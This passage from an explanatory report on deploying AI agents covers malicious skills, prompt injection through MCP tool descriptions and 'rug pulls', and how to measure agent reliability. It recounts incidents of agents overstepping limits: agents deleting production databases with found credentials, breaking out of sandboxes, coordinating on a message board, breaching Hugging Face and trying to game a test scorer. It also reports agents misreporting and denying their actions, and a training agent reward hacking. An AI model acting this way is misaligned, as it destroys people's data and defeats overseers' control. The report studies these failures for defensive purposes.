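ClawHub runs three scanners, and they rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for the chip company NVIDIA, report that 81.9 percent of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal, which mainly looks for known malware in files, flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a final verdict of "malicious". NVIDIA's scanner, which analyses the instructions, flagged 14 of them. The automated reviewer that gave the verdicts had already seen the scanners'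 results, so these figures don't prove that VirusTotal is better. *After the Party* (2026) also reports that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, and concludes that automated cleanup is not ready.

Registries remove malicious skills once someone finds them. All 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported have been removed, and only 23 of the 627 confirmed in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable on ClawHub three months later. But *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks or claimed to.

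A skill can also change after its review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a site used by AI agents, that told agents to return every few hours and download new instructions. They estimate that Moltbook's operator could have used this to hijack 1.5 million users. They don't allege that he did, and automatic updates are often innocent. But a company that approved the original text would also be accepting whatever the operator wrote later, without reviewing it.

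### Flaws in connectors

A connector built with the Model Context Protocol runs as a small server that offers tools to an agent. Many of the known flaws in these servers are familiar from web security. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concerned the protocol. Most of those were rated critical or high in severity, and many let an attacker run commands or read files outside the permitted folder. The sample is small, and researchers tend to report serious flaws first.

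*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested connectors directly, including how they responded to hostile input. It found 640 servers reachable from the internet, fully tested 414 of them and obtained official registration for 68 vulnerabilities. One server may have several flaws, so this does not mean that 68 servers were faulty. Companies also run many connectors on internal networks, where a survey of the internet would not find them.

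The model reads the descriptions of a connector's tools to decide which one to use, so an attacker who controls a description can add instructions to it. The attacker can also wait until the customer has approved the connector and then change what a tool does, which security researchers call a "rug pull". An update to ordinary software can do something similar, but with a connector the attacker may need to change only one sentence in a tool's description.

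Amazon Q had another flaw in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that opening a malicious project could make the software automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. SC Media reports that an attacker could have used this to steal a developer's active cloud credentials, and might have delivered the project as a fake coding test for a job applicant. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch on 12 May.

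SC Media says the commands ran without the user's consent. AWS says the user first had to accept the editor's prompt to trust the project. Both descriptions may be fair, because a developer who clicks "trust" on a coding test probably means to open the files and may not realize that this also lets the project run commands with their employer's credentials.

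## Why an agent that usually succeeds can still be unfit for a job

The accounts-payable agent made a mistake, as any agent sometimes will, when it paid both the original invoice and the corrected copy. Nobody had attacked it. A company choosing an agent will probably look first at its average success rate, which most benchmarks report. But the average doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same invoice correctly tomorrow, or how much its failures would cost. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions, and an agent can have a high average without being reliable.

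### Errors over a long job

Suppose the company also has the agent close the month's accounts, a job with 100 steps that must all be right. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent and no errors are repaired, it gets the whole job right about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time would get the whole job right about 90 percent of the time. A test of 100 single steps would often fail to tell the two agents apart, because the weaker one has a 37 percent chance of making no errors.

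In practice, the steps depend on each other. The agent's earlier output stays in its context window, so a wrong supplier code at step 12 may produce wrong entries at steps 13 to 40. These later errors make the failed job harder to clean up, but if testers measured the 99 percent on steps with correct inputs, they don't change the 37 percent, because the job had already failed at step 12.

If the 99 percent is instead an average over all the steps in real jobs, the share of jobs that succeed can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. Each job contains one error on average. If errors come in groups of five, only one job in five has any, so 80 percent of jobs succeed. If every job has exactly one error, none succeed. The same error rate per step is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0 to 99 percent for whole jobs, so the company has to test whole jobs.

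An agent can become much more reliable by correcting its own errors as it works. If comparing its totals with the bank statement lets it fix nine errors in ten, a step that succeeded 99 percent of the time in effect succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. But some mistakes produce no sign that the agent could detect. If it pays the wrong account, for example, the bank sends the same confirmation as for the right one.

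### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Two agents that each handle 80 percent of invoices correctly may not be equally useful. One might fail on every invoice in a foreign currency, a fifth of the total, and never on the rest. The company could send foreign invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The other might have an 80 percent chance of getting any given invoice right, so the company couldn't predict which ones it would get wrong. In a demonstration that allowed five independent tries at an invoice, this second agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, but it would succeed all five times only 33 percent of the time.

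*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, introduces twelve measures that can tell such agents apart, grouped under four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton team released the study in February 2026 and later published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The team ran each task five times, scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. The agent that fails only on foreign invoices would score 1, because p is always 0 or 1. The erratic agent, with p at 0.8, would score 0.36. Other measures compare the actions the agent took in each run, their order, and the time and money it used.

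**Robustness** is how much of its success the agent keeps when conditions change. To test this, the team injected faults into tool calls with 20 percent probability, renamed and reformatted the data tools returned, and reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning.

**Predictability** is how well the agent's confidence predicts its results. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures.

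**Safety**, in this narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. Another language model read the records of each task and graded the violations. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

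Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, and the three companies' models were about equally reliable. Newer models were better calibrated and broke far fewer rules. They also handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently. Consistency remained low, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a serious concern for any company that wants an agent to pay invoices.

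Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse at it. This matters if a company wants a clerk to review only the doubtful cases. If an agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 actions and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, a clerk who reviews the 1,000 actions with the lowest confidence will not see about 45 of the errors.

The flat trend in consistency could be partly due to models moving from certain failure to occasional success. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, while a better one that solves it half the time scores 0, although no company would prefer the first. The team designed the score this way because they wanted measures that were independent of accuracy, but this means the consistency score alone is not enough to choose an agent.

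Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that enough capability would make a separate measure of reliability redundant. An agent that got everything right would be consistent, but companies have to choose among imperfect agents, and in these tests the more capable model was often not the more consistent one. The evidence is narrow because it comes from only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

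### How much shorter the task has to be

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes figures that show how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it more reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It indicates how difficult a task the model can do, and an agent typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

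METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In METR's 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent. Its horizon at 80 percent was 3 hours 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), or 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. To cut the failure rate from half to a fifth, a user had to give GPT-5 tasks about one-fifth as long and Mythos Preview tasks at most a quarter as long, whichever 80 percent figure is used.

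A company would not let an agent pay invoices if one payment in five went wrong. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph built on 50 percent success does not address reliable performance at all. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 suggests, roughly, that it would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. The curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success (odds of 1 to 1) on tasks of 137 minutes, and raising the odds to 4 to 1 (80 percent) shortens the task about 5.5 times. Odds of 99 to 1 take about 3.3 such steps, since 4^3.3 is roughly 99, and dividing 137 minutes by 5.5 that many times gives this estimate. The true figure could be quite different. Fithian (2026), in *On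 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute ones. If the same holds for office work, giving an agent ten-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones might not make it much more reliable.

A horizon also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore between the two invoice agents. A company could safely use it for the tasks where it always succeeds, but only after running its own tasks several times to find out which those are.

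METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon grew from 25 minutes to 3 or 4 hours in about nine months. This growth is compatible with the finding that reliability has hardly improved, because METR measures how often a model succeeds at tasks of a given length, while Rabanser and colleagues tried to remove the effect of success rate from their scores. A model can become able to do much longer tasks and still be erratic on tasks near its limit.

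*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The success rate is presumably METR's usual 50 percent. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment, which the update also included. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

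Time horizon measurements are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it used before November. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

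Office work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR says its agents did worse on messier tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits very few of its tasks are "punishing". A programmer who makes a mistake in a test environment can usually try again, but a wrong payment may be final.

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents on their own staff's work, and the horizons are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools. By his calculation, benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as the Google result and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Part of the gap comes from how people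 measure a task's length, because an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Accounting for that would still leave at least a threefold gap.

OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI warns that better models may not explain all of the rise, because staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Success by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring the training of models to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run them. A company that relied on the average would trust the agent too much with some jobs and too little with others.

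### Rare errors and short trials

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what each error costs. Suppose the accounts-payable agent takes 10,000 actions a month and each saves $3 of staff time, for a monthly saving of $30,000. If 0.5 percent of those actions are mistakes that cost $40 each to fix, the company spends $2,000 a month fixing 50 mistakes, which it can easily afford.

Suppose also that in one action out of 100,000 the agent makes an error that costs $5 million, such as sending a whole file of payments to the wrong accounts. The company would average one of these errors every ten months, for an expected cost of $500,000 a month. These errors are 500 times rarer than the $40 mistakes, but they cost 250 times as much in total. They turn a gain of $28,000 a month into an expected loss of $472,000 a month.

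A one-month trial would probably miss this risk. The chance of 10,000 actions without a single $5 million error is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90 percent. The company would count roughly 50 small mistakes, estimate their cost quite accurately, and conclude that the agent pays for itself. If the company then deployed the agent, it would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one $5 million error in the first year.

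If an agent completes n independent actions without a certain error, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the error's rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such actions, this limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. An error rate that high would mean an expected loss of $15 million a month. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the $5 million errors, the company would need to test about 300,000 actions, which would take two and a half years.

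A company can find some rare errors much faster by creating the situations where they could occur. Suppose an agent handles a whole payment file in one action out of 1,000, and gets the file wrong one time in 100. That is an average of one error in 100,000 actions. Testers who gave the agent 300 payment files in a copy of the system would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and might finish within days. This method only works for dangers that somebody has thought of.

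These calculations treat each action as separate, which can also understate the danger. If the bank changes the way it writes dates, the agent might misread every due date on the same morning. The expected cost is also a poor guide to whether the company could survive. A company with $3 million in reserves couldn't cover a $5 million loss, even if it expected only one every ten months on average. A $50,000 payment limit would reduce the expected cost of such errors to $5,000 a month.

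### The comparison with people

A company that demands perfection from an agent may be keeping a worse process, because people make mistakes too. The fair comparison is with the process the agent would replace, including its checks. Suppose the clerks make the $40 mistake in 1 percent of actions, twice as often as the agent. Their small mistakes cost $4,000 a month. If they also make the $5 million error once in 100,000 actions, the agent costs $2,000 a month less in errors and saves staff time as well. The company would then have no good reason to reject the agent over the $5 million error, since it already accepts that risk from its clerks.

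The answer changes if the clerks make the $5 million error only once in a million actions. Their expected loss from that error is then $50,000 a month, compared with $500,000 for the agent, and the agent's savings on small mistakes and staff time are far smaller than the difference. Average accuracy is the same in both versions of the example, but the decision depends on the rate of an error that the company may never have seen.

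Tests of people and AI on the same tasks can understate or overstate AI's abilities. For most tasks, METR bases the human time only on successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent, so the usual figures may be somewhat too low. But METR compares its human test subjects to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project. A clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years would be harder for AI to match.

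The existing process may also catch mistakes that the clerks make. A clerk who finds an invoice odd can ask a colleague, and many companies require a second signature on large payments. If the agent replaces the clerk and the company keeps the second signature, the comparison may well favour the agent. If the company removes both, it should compare the agent with the clerk and the second signer together. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

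A company also usually knows more about the old process. If its clerks have made 10,000 payments a month for ten years, it has a record of 1.2 million payments. If they had made the $5 million error once in every 100,000 payments, the record would show about 12 of them, and the department would remember. A new agent may have a record of only one month, and if the vendor then replaces the model, that record may not predict how the new one will perform.

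## Agents that caused damage without being attacked

Suppose the accounts-payable agent tries to pay an overdue invoice, and the accounting system rejects the payment because no manager has approved the order. A clerk would ask the manager, but the agent searches the company's shared files for another way to finish. It finds the finance director's password in a spreadsheet and uses it to approve the order, without checking whether the manager had a reason for not approving it.

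Unlike the agent that paid a duplicate invoice by mistake, this agent is acting outside its job and can do things that the company's list of approved tools doesn't cover. Several real incidents in 2025 and 2026 followed much the same course. An agent met an obstacle, looked for another way to finish the task, found access that nobody had meant it to use, and acted without checking the consequences.

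Training may encourage this. In its technical report on the most serious of these incidents, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer, found that it had far more control than OpenAI had intended, and used that control to change the time. The post then looked right, so the agent earned its reward, and training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says it trains at too large a scale to easily ensure that every task has an intended solution. Customers also want persistent agents, since one that stopped at every error message would be of little use.

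### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account on X about 30 hours later:

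1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token to do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
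4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

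A few days later, Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident register, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30 hours seem to come from Crane's post, where he said he had waited that long for an answer about recovery. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup.

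Much of this account comes only from Crane. Railway could see in its own records that someone had used a valid token to delete a production volume, and how much access the token carried, but not what the agent had been working on, which rules PocketOS had given it or what it wrote afterwards. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent found the token on the user's machine, but Railway may have learned this from Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the agent was working in the test environment. Both could be right, because a test environment offers little protection if it contains credentials for the live system.

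Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop an agent from altering or destroying a production system, but they did not stop this one. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files against explicit instructions and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. He criticizes Railway more harshly because it carried out an irreversible request without asking for confirmation, stored backups on the same volume as the data, and, he says, gave every token full permissions. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article, noting only that PocketOS had been paying for Anthropic's best model. Neither his post nor Railway's includes a response from Cursor or Anthropic.

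Railway accepted some of the criticism. Users who deleted something on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by another program took effect at once. Railway has now added the same delay for those requests. Tom's Hardware took Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some fault. But Railway disagrees with Crane about tokens. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project, and writes that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

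Crane says less about PocketOS's own part. The company had left a working token where its agent could read it, and it seems to have kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says nobody would have stored the token if Railway had made clear what the token could do, which is believable. But the agent's bad guess led to the loss of the database only because PocketOS had stored that token and Railway acted on the agent's request without delay. Tokens with narrower permissions and separate backups would help whatever model a company uses.

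### Replit and the instruction to change nothing

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit had deleted another production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the agent and describing the project on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

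The Replit agent was already working with the live database, so it did not have to search for a credential. The case therefore shows little about how agents find access, but it is a better example than PocketOS of an agent ignoring instructions, because Lemkin's instruction clearly covered what the agent did. The PocketOS agent later quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a rented disk is not a git command, so the agent would have had to understand that the rule also applied to more harmful actions.

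A written instruction only makes some outputs less likely. If the model produces a forbidden command anyway, the software around it will still run the command, and over a long enough job even an agent that nearly always follows its instructions is likely to break one. Writing the instruction in capitals may help a little. Taking away the agent's permission to delete the database prevents the deletion, unless the agent finds another access token that allows it.

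Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said such a deletion should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating customers' development databases from their production databases, restricting the agent's access rather than relying on a better-worded instruction.

Lemkin also got his data back. The agent had told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, would not work, but it worked when he tried it. PocketOS's backups had also seemed to be gone but were not. A company that loses data this way should ask its provider what can be recovered, rather than rely on the agent's answer, before it starts rebuilding records by hand.

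### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane treats this reply as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Replit agent, asked a similar question, wrote that it had panicked when a database query came back empty.

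A model generates these explanations the same way it generates any other output. When Crane's question reached the agent, the context window contained the rules, the record of the agent's commands, the news that the database was gone, and an angry user's demand for an explanation. A model continuing this text is likely to apologize and identify which rules the commands broke. A different model that had deleted nothing would probably write much the same apology if given the same text. Anyone who read the record could therefore have learned most of what the reply contains.

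The agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging could be informative, and it may be true. But the agent keeps no separate record of the calculations that produced the command, so it has to reconstruct its reasons from the text, much as an outsider would. The Replit agent's "panicked" is what a person might write after such a mistake, and Lemkin can't learn from it what happened inside the model. That agent was also wrong about a simple fact, the rollback. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them come from the chatbot.

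An agent's denials aren't reliable evidence either. In November 2026, the security company NewCore reported that xAI's Grok Bot had denied actions that NewCore says the bot took, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. An investigator needs the commands the agent ran, the provider's logs and the text in the agent's context when it acted.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more useful. Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Investigators can compare this text with what the agent did next, and the agent did not write it in reply to an accusation. It may still be incomplete. The investigators of the largest incident so far relied heavily on such records.

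### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had hijacked them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial products from doing such work. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software, then found and used other people's credentials that were exposed on the web. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI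 never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an improvised board on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

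Some of the agents' tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An agent with a small reasoning budget would more often have used it up before finding the board.

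Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face's investigators thought the same. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look honest. Their account is probably more accurate because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They acknowledged limits, including gaps in the records and the use of other AI agents to help read them (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026).

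OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' traffic brought down the shared service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and closed the routes to the internet that they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

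Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI agrees that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. This looks like an ordinary organisational failure, in which the people who saw a strange test result were not the ones who would have recognised an intrusion.

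Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff back to the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

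The damage to Hugging Face's customers appears to have been small. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Because an intruder with that much access could have done far more, Hugging Face had to investigate as if the agents had.

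### Faulty test settings and working restrictions

Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests.

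If a test is misconfigured, an agent told to break into a target may be able to reach a real company and harm it while roughly following its instructions. The people who set up the test are mainly at fault, and they can find the mistake by checking the settings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had restricted the agents, but they got past the restriction by using flaws that nobody knew about. Checking the settings would not have revealed those flaws, so a company can guard against them only by having backup restrictions in case one fails.

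Some cases fit neither description well. In May, OpenAI gave agents in some training runs internet access through an approved service. A few of them found strangers' Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used them. The agents were allowed online and the credentials worked, but nobody had authorised the agents to use them. This resembles the PocketOS case, where the token was also valid.

The public record does not settle the same question in the Australian case. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He separately refers to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, presumably including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If he is right,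 a government had to deal with unauthorised access to its records by a system it had never bought or used.

The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Google's Gemini agents "were used in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit". It does not specify whether a person directed the agents, and it gives no further details. If someone did direct them, the incident was ordinary misuse.

The incidents at Meta arose from its staff's everyday use rather than security tests. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Reuters, reports that more than 24 posts on Meta's internal network described unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. One employee received a reminder to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and realised that Muse had read it. The employee did not recall giving Muse access to other applications. Meta's spokesman said the access to Signal messages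 and the unprompted behaviour were isolated incidents, and attributed several of the worrying actions to hallucination, meaning the model made something up. Hallucination would not explain how Muse knew about a real message, though it might explain a false report of an action.

NewCore's report on Grok Bot describes how restrictions kept two of the agents from obtaining any employee data, although they made 31 attempts in five days to reach applications on employees' accounts, including email and calendars. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every application it had ever been connected to. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it has reason to publicise such behaviour. Like Replit's agent, Grok Bot disregarded a plain instruction, but it did no damage because it no longer had access to the applications.

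### What the incidents cost the developers

OpenAI found that its agents in the July incident had used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and it said it would notify the owners. It reported no evidence of wider harm to those services. It also told the maker of the supporting software about the flaws, since other customers presumably needed them fixed too.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly everything that used the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. It kept ExploitGym switched off and restricted its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". No customers used these models, so OpenAI could turn them off without interrupting a service. A company that relied on an agent to handle invoices or customer support would find it much harder to shut that agent down.

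In its August report, OpenAI also promised faster responses. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to California's complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, an agent in a training run left its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If the allegation is correct, detection had improved a great deal since July, but OpenAI still took too long to stop the run.

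Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The delay probably cost OpenAI more than the July shutdowns, because it had intended to sell this model.

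State officials began asking questions in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the office had joined a coalition of 15 states. It wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which was only used internally. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

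The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit. Some of the incidents may not have involved a successful attack on outsiders, since an agent can leave its sandbox without breaking into anything. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details that people outside the company would need to tell how many were serious.

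OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosures give his claim some support, but they do little to rebut the charge that OpenAI saw warnings in May and June and carried on. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit became public.

California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for the company. A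 court might count the violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. Still, the orders are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

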